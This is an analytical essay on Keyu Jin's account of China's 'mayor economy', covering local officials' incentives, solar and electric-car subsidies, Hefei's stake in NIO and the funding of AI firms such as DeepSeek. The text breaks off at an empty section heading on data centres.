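# Keyu Jin on China's "mayor economy" and state-guided innovation

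## How Jin says the mayor economy works

Keyu Jin is an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, formerly at the London School of Economics, who studies China's growth, saving and trade. Her book *The New China Playbook* (2023) tries to explain to Western readers how a country with weak legal institutions, heavy state involvement in finance and a modest income per head came to compete at the frontier of technology. Much of her answer is what she calls the mayor economy, an economy driven by local leaders who compete with one another. In The China Project's *Parsing out China's political economy*, the transcript of a podcast interview, she says that she kept hearing the phrase in China (*shizhang jingji*) and does not know who started it. "Mayor" here also covers provincial governors, party secretaries and even village chiefs.

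Jin argues that economic decisions are more decentralised in China than in the United States. This runs against a common picture of China, in which a handful of people in Beijing run everything, though she agrees that they hold political power very tightly.

### From Beijing to the factory gate

The central government chooses priorities, such as artificial intelligence or electric cars, and leaves provinces and cities to carry them out. Local officials comply because Beijing controls their careers. In a July 2025 lecture, printed in the World Bank's *A Book Talk with Keyu Jin* (2025), Jin said the central government can promote them, demote them or put them in jail. A Chinese mayor therefore has to please superiors, while an American mayor has to please voters, who might prefer spending on schools and health care.

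Local leaders control land, licences and project approvals, and they can get banks to lend. They also compete with one another. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Keyu Jin*, Jin takes the part of a mayor of Nanjing who checks the growth figures of the city next door because its mayor wants the same job. Economists call this a promotion tournament, in which officials win promotion by outperforming their peers on a measure that their superiors choose.

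A mayor who needs growth, jobs and tax revenue needs successful companies, and in Jin's telling the most productive companies are usually private ones. So officials court them by offering cheap land, arranging loans, clearing permits, helping to recruit staff and bringing suppliers into the same district. Her favourite example is Hefei, which rescued the electric-car maker NIO. Successful companies also bring prestige, as the AI company DeepSeek did when it made its home city of Hangzhou famous overnight. Jin contrasts this "helping hand" with the "grabbing hand", the official who lives off local business. She thinks two things restrain such officials. If one city squeezes a firm, the firm can move to another and help the rival official there, and Beijing rotates officials before they can settle into a local network (every five years or so, she said at the World Bank; every two to three,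 she told The China Project).

Her evidence for the helping hand is weaker than her account suggests. She cites research in which the firms with the closest government ties are also more productive, but the same pattern would appear if officials attached themselves to firms that were already doing well. The same career incentives have also produced very different cities. Jin showed the World Bank audience a "clean and friendly" index, which rates local governments on how free they are of corruption and how well they treat private firms. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Hangzhou rank near the top, while regions rich in natural resources tend to be more corrupt and more extractive. Her explanation is that Shenzhen, a former fishing village with little land, had to rely on enterprise. She presents this as one correlation and allows that there may be others. If she is right, the tournament cannot be the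 whole mechanism, because mayors in resource-rich regions can meet growth targets without supporting entrepreneurs.

### New industries and established ones

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, land, credit, purchasing or rules. Much of Jin's case rests on a distinction between using it to catch up in established industries and using it to start new ones. At the World Bank, she said that a lot of China's catch-up policies have not worked very well, whereas policies to jump-start new industries have. Her standard example of a failure is petrol engines, and she also cites chips before the American export controls.

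Jin argues that a government can add more in a new industry than in an established one, where foreign leaders have years of accumulated skill that cheap land can't make up for. In a new industry, nobody has much of a lead and the supply chain barely exists. A government that can get battery makers, component suppliers and charging stations going at the same time does what a market would do slowly, or perhaps never. She says the state should withdraw once enough firms are competing, because officials are bad at picking winners and a great deal of capital goes to companies that fail.

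The distinction is easier to draw afterwards than beforehand, because an industry that China has come to lead is apt to look like one that lacked strong incumbents. Still, one can check its prediction that the same officials with the same incentives should do well in some industries and badly in others.

### Where the money came from

For many years the money came from land. Urban land in China belongs to the state, and local governments sell developers the right to build on it. A new housing district brings shops, services and jobs. New factories raise the value of the land around them, so the next sale brings in more. Jin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a local leader is in effect "an equity owner of the entire city". Local governments invested the proceeds from land sales in companies, infrastructure and more building.

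A few years ago, Beijing cracked down on property speculation, and local revenue shrank along with the property market. APARC's *The Economist Quotes Jean Oi on China's Economic Paradox*, a Stanford research centre's notice about a June 2026 article, refers to a local government debt crisis. It describes Beijing as betting that China will dominate frontier technology before the old model of land sales and construction collapses. That bet looks hard to win given Jin's own numbers. In *Keyu Jin assesses China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a commentary from April 2026, Jin puts high-end manufacturing at roughly 6% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) and adds that it brings local governments little revenue compared with property. Mayors may still want to build national champions but no longer have the money to do so.

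### The yardstick moves

Superiors long judged mayors by GDP growth, a single number they could observe and compare across cities. Jin says other aims came to matter too after 2013, first financial stability and later jobs, social stability, "common prosperity" (the party's slogan for a fairer spread of wealth) and technological strength. She calls technology an implicit yardstick, as local governments dream of unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) and each wants a champion of its own. She says this also explains overcapacity, since the country does not need a separate electric car brand for each of 80 cities.

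Jin argues that officials respond to what their superiors punish and reward, and can safely ignore the rest. Her clearest example of how these yardsticks work is pollution. Beijing asked local governments to protect the environment, but very little happened for a couple of years, because a mayor who took the request seriously would have lost ground on growth. Then the central government began to penalise officials for pollution, and within a few years Jin was seeing blue skies over Beijing. This is an anecdote, and a proper test would compare cities that faced the penalty with cities that did not.

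Jin told the World Bank audience that the newer aims are hard to measure and often conflict with growth, and she counts this among the reasons for the slowdown. In an earlier interview with The Wire China about the book, she had described the longer list of aims more favorably, as a sign that China was leaving its old playbook behind.

### Why mayors prefer factories to pensions

Household consumption is one of the government's aims, but mayors have never been judged on it, and Jin thinks this helps explain why Chinese households spend so little. The following example uses invented numbers to show the logic.

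Two mayors, A and B, each have 100 units of money to divide between factories and pensions. Their superiors will promote the one whose city reports the higher output. A unit spent on factories adds 2 to output, while a unit spent on pensions adds only 1, through pensioners' spending in local shops. If both mayors split the money evenly, each city produces 150 and each mayor has an even chance of promotion. If A then moves ten units from pensions to factories, A's output rises to 160, which would win A the promotion. B can make the same calculation, so B moves twenty, and they continue until neither city has anything left for pensions. Each city then produces 200, and each mayor again has an even chance of promotion.

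Output has risen by a third, which is why such a yardstick can work well for a poor country. But the competition has left neither mayor better placed, the pensions are gone, and the extra goods must be sold to people who now have one more reason to save.

Jin proposes that superiors include household consumption when they score mayors. Suppose they give it a weight of *w*, and a unit spent on pensions raises consumption by 1 while a unit spent on factories does not change it. A factory unit still scores 2, and a pension unit now scores 1 + *w*. With a weight of one half, a pension unit scores 1.5, and both mayors keep building factories. Pensions score higher only when *w* is greater than 1. In this simple model, mayors would then spend all the money on pensions, but in a real city each additional factory adds less than the last, so a mayor would split the money between the two. For the proposal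 to work, consumption would have to count for a lot in an official's targets, and someone would have to measure it in a way that mayors could not easily inflate.

A further difficulty, which Jin half acknowledges, is that the bias towards production may come from Beijing, which sets the criteria for judging mayors. She says Beijing sees production as the real source of economic power and is averse to stimulating demand. Jin (2014) had already criticised the government's bias towards a production-based economy in *Has China's growth only just begun?* If the bias does come from Beijing, the mayors' incentives are a result of it, and the criteria would not change until Beijing changed its mind. She also attributes weak spending to a thin safety net, falling home values, and high unemployment among the young, who would otherwise be the keenest spenders. Nothing she cites shows how much of the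 shortfall is due to the mayors' incentives.

The shortfall is large. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, who chaired her talk, pointed out that China's household consumption had stayed at around 40% of GDP for ten years, compared with 60% in India. Official growth was 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that retail sales in March were only 1.7% higher than a year before. The commission, which advises the US Congress, is critical of Beijing, but the figures fit what Jin says.

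Her April 2026 commentary starts from the same contrast: breakthroughs in AI, electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing are accelerating while growth keeps slowing. She calls the slowdown structural rather than cyclical. She says the old model was very good at expanding supply but poor at raising demand, and that only consumption is big enough to carry the economy, because the technology sectors, though impressive, are too small. She is encouraged by the five-year plan for 2026–30, and above all by pensions. A rural pension averages about $35 a month, less than 7% of what an urban retiree gets, and she expects it to reach about $85 within three years and $140 within five. She cites some estimates that this change alone would raise consumption by 5 to 10 percentage points of GDP. She doesn't mention the idea of scoring officials on consumption, which is odd given how much she emphasized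 their incentives the year before.

The Berlin research institute MERICS reads the same plan differently. In *China's new five-year plan will embrace industry*, it sees the plan as a sign that China means to keep and expand its position as the world's factory, after a year in which the trade surplus grew by 20% to a record $1.2 trillion. Beijing has since gone further in Jin's direction, at least on paper. Caixin Global's *Fixing China's Consumption Bottleneck* (2026) reports the first national five-year plan devoted to consumption, with 28 tasks. By Jin's reasoning, the consumption plan's effect will depend on whether officials' promotions are tied to those tasks.

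### Does growth win promotion?

This assumes that a good score advances an official's career. Economists proposed this long before Jin. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued in 1993, and again with Eric Maskin in 2000, that the central government had created yardstick competition among provincial leaders. In 2001, Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer attributed China's growth mainly to officials' hopes of promotion.

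The best-known evidence in favour comes from Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They tracked top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a database of members' biographies to study who rose within the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred people from which the party draws its top leadership. Their main finding, quoted in The American Prospect (2012), was no evidence that the party rewarded strong growth with higher rank. According to Kostka and Yu's (2015) summary of the study, factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did matter.

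The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because they concern different outcomes. Li and Zhou study whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office. Shih and colleagues study rank within the party elite, where patrons may well matter more. Growth may also matter at lower levels of government, where most of Jin's mayors are, but the findings there conflict too. *Incentive or Selection?*, a study of the leaders of 335 cities from 1999 to 2009, finds that faster growth relative to other places significantly raised the chance of promotion. Kostka and Yu, however, cite a 2008 book by the political scientist Pierre Landry as finding that the system neither rewarded municipal leaders for growth nor penalised those who lagged.

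Even the result of Shih and colleagues is compatible with part of Jin's mechanism, since a leader who rises by collecting revenue has good reason to want thriving firms to tax. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem for her. Li and Zhou's data stop in 1995 and the city data in 2009, and Shih and colleagues published in March 2012, before Xi Jinping took over the party. These studies test whether officials competed for promotion on GDP, but they don't test whether mayors are now promoted for unicorns. That claim matters most for her account of recent technology, and it rests largely on her own conversations with officials and entrepreneurs.

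Jin thinks the tournament has changed. Under the old rules, an official who tried a radical reform and succeeded became a national hero, and other cities copied the reform. Now, she told the Lex Fridman Podcast, China has gone from "an entrepreneurial state to a safe state". At the World Bank she linked this partly to the anti-corruption campaign, which broke up many crooked dealings between officials and business but also made officials wary of being seen with entrepreneurs. "Today, who wants to stick their neck out?" she asked. This fits poorly with her picture of mayors racing to build the next champion. Perhaps the two are consistent if backing an industry that Beijing has already named is the safe choice. That would explain why so many cities make the same product, and it would mean that the competition now produces more imitation than experiment.

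### The charge of rosiness

Reviewers have praised the book as a guide. The Irish Times' *Three new perspectives on China's global ambitions* (2023) said there was "no better place to start" for understanding China today. Gill was less sure, and told Jin that the book was "very positive". He asked how a member of a global elite could know what ordinary Chinese people experience, and said that she showed a good deal of faith in a government whose recent record included the campaign against big companies, the zero-Covid policy and the property bust.

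Some critics go further and call her pro-Beijing. The Book Review India's *A Burgeoning World Power, its Past, and its Potential Future* notes that her father was a deputy finance minister and then headed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists China's banking regulator among the bodies she has worked with. In reply, she told The China Project that people in China call her too pro-Western, and that in Western media she tries to "overcorrect a little bit" for coverage she finds too narrow. This candid answer is a reason to discount her public statements slightly. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes a harsher, earlier line of hers, that "the state sector is choking the private sector", which is hard to reconcile with the helping hand.

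Gill's argument about capital was stronger than the one about Jin's background. He said China has needed far more new capital for each unit of extra output than South Korea or Japan did at the same stage. Jin called the model's costs "massive" but still judged it a net positive, and asked what would have happened without it. Gill offered South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as comparisons. Jin answered that little can be learned from such small places about a country of 1.4 billion people, which is fair for Hong Kong but much less so for South Korea. Her better reply was to ask how a country could build a dominant car industry within ten years without the state's push.

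## Solar panels, electric cars and batteries

Jin's main statistical evidence for the mayor economy is a pair of maps showing how many patents solar companies filed in each Chinese city. The 2005 map is almost empty. On the 2019 map, colour covers much of the country, and black circles mark the cities that subsidised the industry. Jin told the World Bank audience that production and innovation had grown fastest in the circled cities. The maps can't show that the subsidies caused this growth, because mayors may have subsidised solar where it was already doing well.

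### What the solar subsidies did

Jin's lecture slides (2025) credit the maps to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2024), a study that tries to separate cause from coincidence. The team gathered data on 1,718 solar manufacturers in 358 cities, mostly for 2004 to 2020. They also searched a national database of laws and regulations and found 78 city solar policies that offered a specific sum of money. By 2020, 43 cities had adopted at least one.

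Some of these subsidies rewarded production. Hefei, for example, offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line. Others rewarded innovation. Guilin promised 10,000 yuan to any firm certified as a provincial research centre. The most common kind supported demand by paying people to install panels.

The team compared the subsidising cities with a weighted average of cities that never subsidised solar, choosing the weights so that the average followed the same path as the subsidising cities before the subsidies began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's firms filed 10 patents a year before the subsidy and 30 afterwards, while the weighted average rose from 10 to 22. The estimated effect of the subsidy is the city's increase of 20 minus the average's increase of 12, or 8 patents a year.

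The actual estimate for patents was 0.496 on a scale close to a logarithm, which converts to a rise of about 64% (*e*^0.496 − 1 ≈ 0.64). For an average city, that is an increase from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year. Revenue, exports and the number of firms also rose, and the effects lasted at least 13 years. Because Chinese patents are easy to get, the team also weighted them by how often later patents cited them, and the result held.

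The type of subsidy mattered a great deal:

| Subsidy | Cities by 2020 | Change in patents | Change in number of solar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 30 | +27% (not statistically significant) | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Production | 19 | +139% | +46% |
| Production and innovation together | 10 | +189% | +51% |

(The percentages are approximate conversions of the study's estimates. Some cities had more than one type.)

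Jin concluded instead from solar and electric cars that innovation subsidies and demand-side policies matter, while investment subsidies do not. The solar study supports her on innovation, but every city that offered innovation subsidies also offered production subsidies, so the estimate is for the two together. The study has no separate category for investment subsidies. The closest thing in it, help with new production lines, counts as a production subsidy, and production subsidies worked well. Demand subsidies had no clear effect on local firms, because a city that pays for installation can buy its panels from anywhere in China. Jin also said that solar policies spread to over 100 cities, more than twice the study's number. She may have been counting looser policies, as the team found many that offered only encouragement or information, and these had no effect. Her remark also covered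 electric cars, which she is studying with co-authors, so it may rest partly on other evidence.

For the earliest subsidies, from 2007, the team could match cities using only three years of earlier data. A mayor who pays a subsidy is also likely to help in other ways, and it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of that other help. This is less of a problem for Jin, who argues that the whole package matters and that the "softer" help counts for a lot.

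Growth in one city may also come at the expense of another. In a later version of the study, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) estimated the national effect using a model in which firms can take business from other cities but can also learn from them. In the model, the learning outweighs the lost business, and the subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half the fall in prices. Demand subsidies look better in the national results than in the local ones because the factories that benefit are in China, even if they are in another city. Demand subsidies alone would have raised consumers' gains from electricity by 11.3%, nearly as much as the 12% from the actual mix of subsidies.

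The team's best-known figure is that each dollar of subsidy brought $1.65 in benefits to China, before counting any climate benefit. The benefit counted is extra revenue for manufacturers. Some of that revenue pays for wages and materials, so counting all of it as a gain comes close to assuming that the workers and materials would otherwise have been idle. The team defends this on the grounds that most of the money is spent within China. The figure is better evidence that the subsidies built an industry than that they were the best use of the money.

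In the model, the outcome would have been almost identical if Beijing had spent the same sum on equal subsidies in all 358 cities from 2007. This is awkward for Jin because it suggests that the mayors' choice of where to subsidise added little. Shifting the money towards innovation, by contrast, would have raised consumers' gains from 12% to 52%.

But the uniform scheme would have required Beijing to act in 2007, and the history suggests it would not have. According to IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*, the initiative came almost entirely from local governments, which at first supported factories producing for export. Beijing created a home market only after the 2009 financial crisis, when European governments cut their subsidies and left a large industry short of customers. Because local officials acted first, they deserve more credit here than in Jin's usual account,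 in which Beijing picks the goal and the mayors carry it out.

### Hefei buys into NIO

To show what a mayor does for a company, which the solar study can't, Jin uses the example of Hefei, a city of about five million people in inland Anhui province. In early 2020 the electric-car maker NIO was close to bankruptcy, and private investors had stopped backing it. Hefei offered to buy part of the company.

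That April, NIO (2020) announced that state investors led by a Hefei city company had agreed to put 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) into a new subsidiary, NIO China. NIO moved its main Chinese businesses into the subsidiary and added 4.26 billion yuan of its own. The parties valued those businesses at 17.77 billion yuan, based on 85% of NIO's recent average market value, so the state investors bought at a discount. Their 7 billion yuan gave them 24.1% of the subsidiary (7 / (7 + 4.26 + 17.77)). Of this, Hefei pledged 5 billion yuan for about 17%, and the province and the central government took smaller shares.

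In return, NIO agreed to put its Chinese headquarters in Hefei and to start planning a second factory. Law Insider's *NIO China Investment Agreement* shows that the subsidiary also had to list its shares in China. The investors limited their risk by paying in instalments (five, according to SWFI's *NIO Gets Equity Lifeline from Hefei Government*).

CnTechPost's *Nio bets big for settling China headquarters in Hefei* (2020) lists the city's targets from the preliminary agreement of February 2020, including revenue of 120 billion yuan within four years and 7.8 billion yuan in taxes over five. It is unclear how binding these were. 42HOW's *Is NIO going to make it this time?* notes that a later version of the announcement left out the specific revenue estimate.

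NIO's share price then soared. Hefei sold most of its stake within a year and made up to 5.5 times its investment, according to South China Morning Post's *Betting on tech firms like NIO and BOE pays off*. "From our investment in NIO, we ruthlessly made money," said Yu Aihua, the city's party chief. NIO's headquarters and factories stayed in Hefei after the sale.

NIO has done less well than the investment in it. The company delivered 368,870 cars in the first eleven months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *蔚来发布2026年三季度财报* (2026). It also announced a fourth profitable quarter in a row, but its profit figure excludes share-based pay and money set aside for a shareholder lawsuit. China Money Network's *NIO Inc. Reports Third-Quarter Results in RMB* (2026) shows that with those included, NIO lost 32.8 million yuan in the third quarter. For the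 fourth quarter, NIO expects to deliver 17% to 19% fewer cars than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong outlet now 財經's *蔚來第三季經調整轉賺8.4億人民幣*. Its revenue forecast implies about 121 billion yuan for the whole of 2026, so NIO should reach the old target of 120 billion about two years late.

Hefei therefore profited by buying when the price was very low and selling during a boom in electric-car shares. One case isn't enough to tell whether this was good judgement or good luck.

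### The official as investor

In what Chinese media call the Hefei model, a mayor buys shares in a company. The appeal is that if the company succeeds, the mayor gets part of the profit to spend on the next company, in addition to the jobs and taxes that giving it cheap land could also bring.

Many local governments do this through government guidance funds, which use state money to draw other capital into favoured industries. Suppose a city puts in 20 million yuan, and banks, state companies and private investors add 80 million. A professional manager invests the 100 million in companies. Cities have often required the manager to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local firms. If the multiple is 1.5, the manager has to invest 30 million locally. The industry receives five times what the city put in, but the manager may have to pass over a better company elsewhere.

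The performance of the rest of the portfolio also matters. If a city puts 1 million yuan into each of ten companies, and one returns 5.5 million while the other nine fail, the city has lost 4.5 million. People tell the story of NIO because the investment succeeded, so it is poor evidence about the average investment.

*Investing with the Government*, by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, reports a field experiment on whether private firms in China's venture capital and private equity market want the state as an investor. The researchers showed fund managers profiles of possible investors and randomly varied whether each investor had government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would use their answers to match them with real investors. On average, the managers disliked government investors, and the best-performing firms disliked them most.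 Managers of government-owned firms did not share this dislike, which appeared to come mainly from fear of political interference.

The managers in the experiment run investment firms, so the result isn't direct evidence of what a carmaker would want. But it suggests that if the best managers can raise money elsewhere, the state's guidance funds will tend to end up with the rest. NIO also turned to Hefei only after private investors had turned it down. The state support Jin describes may appeal most to companies that can't raise money elsewhere, some of which, like NIO, deserve saving.

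### Building the supply chain

Jin's point about starting a whole supply chain at once applies most clearly to batteries. Neither a battery maker nor a carmaker wants to build in a city that lacks the other, but a mayor can approach both together. Once they have come, makers of motors and control systems have a reason to follow. Hefei already had a large battery maker, Gotion, when it rescued NIO, and Volkswagen and BYD also built factories there.

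Foreign companies can serve the same purpose. Jin says Shanghai gave Tesla cheap land and "a lot of free cash" for its factory, and that this in some ways saved the company. The city's party secretary at the time was Li Qiang, now China's premier. Tesla became a large and demanding customer for Chinese suppliers, who could use what they learned from it when selling to its Chinese rivals.

China made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The market research firm SNE Research reports that two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, supply about 55% of the batteries in electric cars worldwide.

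Beijing also deserves some of the credit. It paid generous subsidies to buyers of electric cars for more than a decade. From 2015 to 2019 it also kept a list of approved battery makers, which in effect denied those subsidies to cars with South Korean batteries. CATL grew under this protection. No study of electric cars yet separates the contributions of cities and the central government as carefully as the solar study separates subsidised cities from the rest.

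### Eighty cities with a car brand

The same incentives led too many cities to make the same thing, as Jin complains of the 80 cities with electric car brands. Her slides list misallocated capital, unsustainable local debt and local protectionism among the model's downsides. Carmakers with too much capacity have fought a price war since 2023, and in May 2025 BYD cut the prices of some models by as much as a third. Buyers gain from lower prices at first, but carmakers pass the pressure on to suppliers by paying them late.

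Beijing calls this kind of competition "involution" and has taken several measures against it:

- In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to set up investment funds in order to lure companies, and encouraged them to relax the requirement to invest locally.
- In June 2025 large carmakers promised, under official pressure, to pay suppliers within 60 days.
- A revised law against unfair competition took effect in October 2025.
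- In April 2026 the government ended a tax rebate on exported solar panels and reduced the one on batteries.

The rule on investment funds comes closest to addressing the cause, because it restricts what mayors may do to win companies, while the others mostly deal with the results. But as long as superiors reward mayors for having a local champion, a mayor who wants one can look for another way to help it.

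Rivalry between mayors can also split up the national market, because anything that helps a rival's city hurts a mayor's own chances of promotion. If a city needs buses and the best offer comes from a company in the rival's city, buying them would save money but also raise the rival's output. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Zenan Wu (2022) found in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism* that when two cities' leaders compete more intensely for promotion, they award fewer government contracts to firms from each other's cities. Companies, especially those owned by the local government, also invest less in the competing city.

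This problem comes from the tournament itself, and cutting subsidies would not remove it. Solar firms still learned from firms in other cities even though their mayors were rivals, perhaps because a mayor who can steer contracts can't easily stop ideas from spreading.

### Was the waste worth it?

Jin acknowledges the costs but argues that nobody knows in advance which companies will succeed, so a country that wants a new industry quickly has to let many of them try. On this view, most of the money spent on the companies that fail is needed to find the ones that succeed. Competition then eliminates most of them, and she says "80 EV companies will become three in the end". She thinks the state should withdraw after that, and that China has arguably reached that point.

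It is hard to get mayors to stop supporting failing companies. A failing carmaker still employs people and pays local suppliers, and the mayor who lets it close takes the blame, while much of the benefit goes to carmakers in other cities. So the incentives that drew 80 cities into the industry may also keep too many of them in it. Hefei sold its shares early, but they had risen in value. Beijing can force closures, and Jin's slides list the compulsory removal of outdated capacity among its tools. Forced closures would reduce the waste, but they would still be state intervention.

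Waste on this scale is also justified only if a cheaper method would have failed. Gill's comparison of China with South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong is relevant here. When Jin replied that China was too big to compare with them, Gill explained that he was comparing how well their governments made decisions, including how they dealt with mistakes, rather than how rich they had become. Jin answered that parts of China would compare well on that too, since some cities had been governed well and others badly.

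This answer weakens her point about size. If single cities can be compared with Hong Kong, a Chinese province can be compared with South Korea, which has fewer people than Guangdong. South Korea also built a car industry with heavy state support, but it backed a handful of companies and expected them to export. Building that industry took decades, though, and South Korea was catching up in an established field, so its example doesn't show that China could have built its electric car industry as quickly for less money.

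Jin's question about what would have happened without the state has a rough answer for solar. In the model of Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, the industry still grows without the city subsidies, but prices fall only about half as far. In a 2026 summary of their work, they warn against expecting the same in every sector, because firms in a young industry like solar have more left to learn than those in a mature one such as shipbuilding. They also leave open whether China's gains came at the expense of solar firms in other countries.

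## Artificial intelligence

A solar factory brings a mayor's city jobs, tax revenue and a use for its land. A company that trains AI models employs far fewer people, and it may earn little if it releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AI is therefore a harder test of the mayor economy than solar panels or cars, although Jin often mentions it alongside them.

### Invention and diffusion

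Jin's argument about AI starts from the idea that innovation includes what economists call diffusion, which means turning an invention into a product, making it cheap and spreading it through the economy. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the United States will lead for some time in zero-to-one innovation, the creation of new technologies, but that China has the advantage in the later stages. The Chinese government's AI Plus programme aims to push AI into every plausible sector. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) reports a target of 90% of the economy by 2030.

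Widespread adoption of AI could matter more than having the best model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best model raises a firm's productivity by 10% and a cheaper one raises it by 8%. If a fifth of the firms in one country use the best model, the average gain there is 2%. If half the firms in another country use the cheaper one, the average gain is 4%. This would favour China only if its models stay close to the best ones and its firms adopt them faster than firms elsewhere.

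Jin calls the idea of winning "part of the old playbook" and does not predict a Chinese victory, because countries depend on one another and each holds choke points over the others. Using a choke point also weakens it, since rivals start looking for substitutes. She thinks the American and Chinese approaches are compatible, with America earning the most from invention and China making the results cheap. The host who interviewed her for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Is China Winning the Technological Arms Race?* (2026) also doubted the race framing, which he summed up in the slogan "If we don't build it, China will."

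Other writers take a similar view. An essay in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* (2025) describes China's path as going from 1 to 10 rather than from 0 to 1. Hao Chen, who has written a paper on China's AI strategy with Meg Rithmire of Harvard, argues in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that talk of a race obscures what the two countries are competing over.

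### Who paid for DeepSeek?

Jin's main example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was comparable to ChatGPT, and DeepSeek said it had needed far fewer advanced chips, a claim others dispute. Jin stresses that DeepSeek is a private company and asks why the state would want to suppress a firm that has made the country proud.

The evidence on DeepSeek's early funding supports Jin. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained that the fund had created a separate company because its work on large models had no direct connection with finance. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* notes that DeepSeek, unlike most leading Chinese AI firms, did not rely on money from the big technology companies,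 and quotes Liang as saying that he could not have found a commercial reason to start the company. According to Caixin Global's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025), Chinese venture capital funds avoided such risky projects, and hedge funds filled the gap unintentionally.

DeepSeek has since taken outside money. The blog post *DeepSeek valued at 300 billion, Liang Wenfeng invests 20 billion* reports that Liang paid for the first few years himself and later invested again alongside the company's first external investors. Jin's description therefore best fits the years before the breakthrough.

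Some writers give the state more credit. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) notes that the authorities in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, listed High-Flyer as a "national high-tech enterprise" in December 2023. Radio Free Asia infers support "at the highest level" from this status, which brings tax breaks and research subsidies. But hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold the same status, so it is weak evidence of such support for any one of them. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* reports that in 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national plan for data security standards. This is somewhat stronger evidence, and suggests that officials knew and respected the company, though not that they paid for it.

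Scanlon (2025) argues more broadly in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the breakthrough reflects years of Chinese investment in AI and a successful mix of government support and private incentives. This could well be true of the engineers DeepSeek hired and the universities that trained them, but it doesn't explain why R1 came from a hedge fund rather than from one of the companies the state had chosen to support.

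### What Hangzhou provided

Hangzhou had long courted technology companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* traces some of its policies to the mid-2000s, when Xi Jinping was Zhejiang's party secretary. Li Qiang, who later brought Tesla to Shanghai, governed the province from 2013 to 2016 and made it much easier to start a business there, according to The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek?* (2025).

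*Inside DeepSeek and the Other Little Dragons Transforming Hangzhou* describes what the city offers now. Hangzhou puts 15% of its yearly revenue into technology. Graduates looking for work can stay free for a week in city-managed housing, and the most skilled get help with housing costs. When the video game company Game Science ran out of office space, the city found some, then kept two more buildings empty for three years in case the company needed them. The company's founder has said local support was a key reason for moving there.

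This support fits Jin's description of the helping hand, but the best example is a games company. No comparable support for DeepSeek before January 2025 is publicly known. Unlike NIO, DeepSeek had a rich founder and did not need rescuing.

Hangzhou may still have helped by being a good place to run a company. ChinaTalk's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* argues that because the city could not match Beijing or Shanghai in venture capital or elite talent, its officials learned to serve companies rather than direct them. This is plausible, and close to Jin's own explanation for Shenzhen, but hard to test. Nobody has compared Hangzhou with similar cities to measure the effect of its style of government, as the solar study did for subsidies. Zhejiang University is another possible explanation, since its alumni founded four of the city's six best-known start-ups.

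Unlike solar firms, the leading model developers cluster in a few cities, mainly Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is in Beijing. If local subsidies were the main reason these companies emerged, more of them should have appeared in cities with little to offer besides subsidies.

After DeepSeek's breakthrough, officials behaved much as Jin would expect. Li Qiang, by then premier, had met Liang in January 2025. In February, Zhejiang's party secretary held a meeting with local technology firms, but DeepSeek was not on the list. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), Trivium China thinks the company more likely declined an invitation than never received one. Officials in other cities began to want a DeepSeek of their own. Beijing responded with more lending for technology and a new national venture fund, according to GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek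 changed China’s AI ambitions*. Jin is right that a successful AI company makes a mayor look good, but most of the official enthusiasm for DeepSeek came after its success.

### Government as venture capitalist

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares where China's government and private venture capital funds invested, how promising the companies looked before the investment and how they did afterwards. The paper estimates that government funds invested about $900 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, more than a fifth of it in AI companies.

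The government funds invested across more of the country than private funds did. They also chose companies with weaker records, and those companies then improved. Private investors often invested in a company after a government fund did, especially when the fund came from the company's home area. This may be because local officials know things about local firms that distant investors don't, so other investors treat their investment as a recommendation.

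The improvement is harder to interpret because companies that an investor picks at a low point tend to recover somewhat anyway, and a local government that buys shares in a company may also become its customer. But the pattern fits the experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, in which the best private fund managers were the least interested in government money. Unlike DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it, the companies that benefit most from state funds seem to be those that private investors have overlooked. Supporting these companies may be how state funds help AI spread to more cities.

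### Data centres without customers

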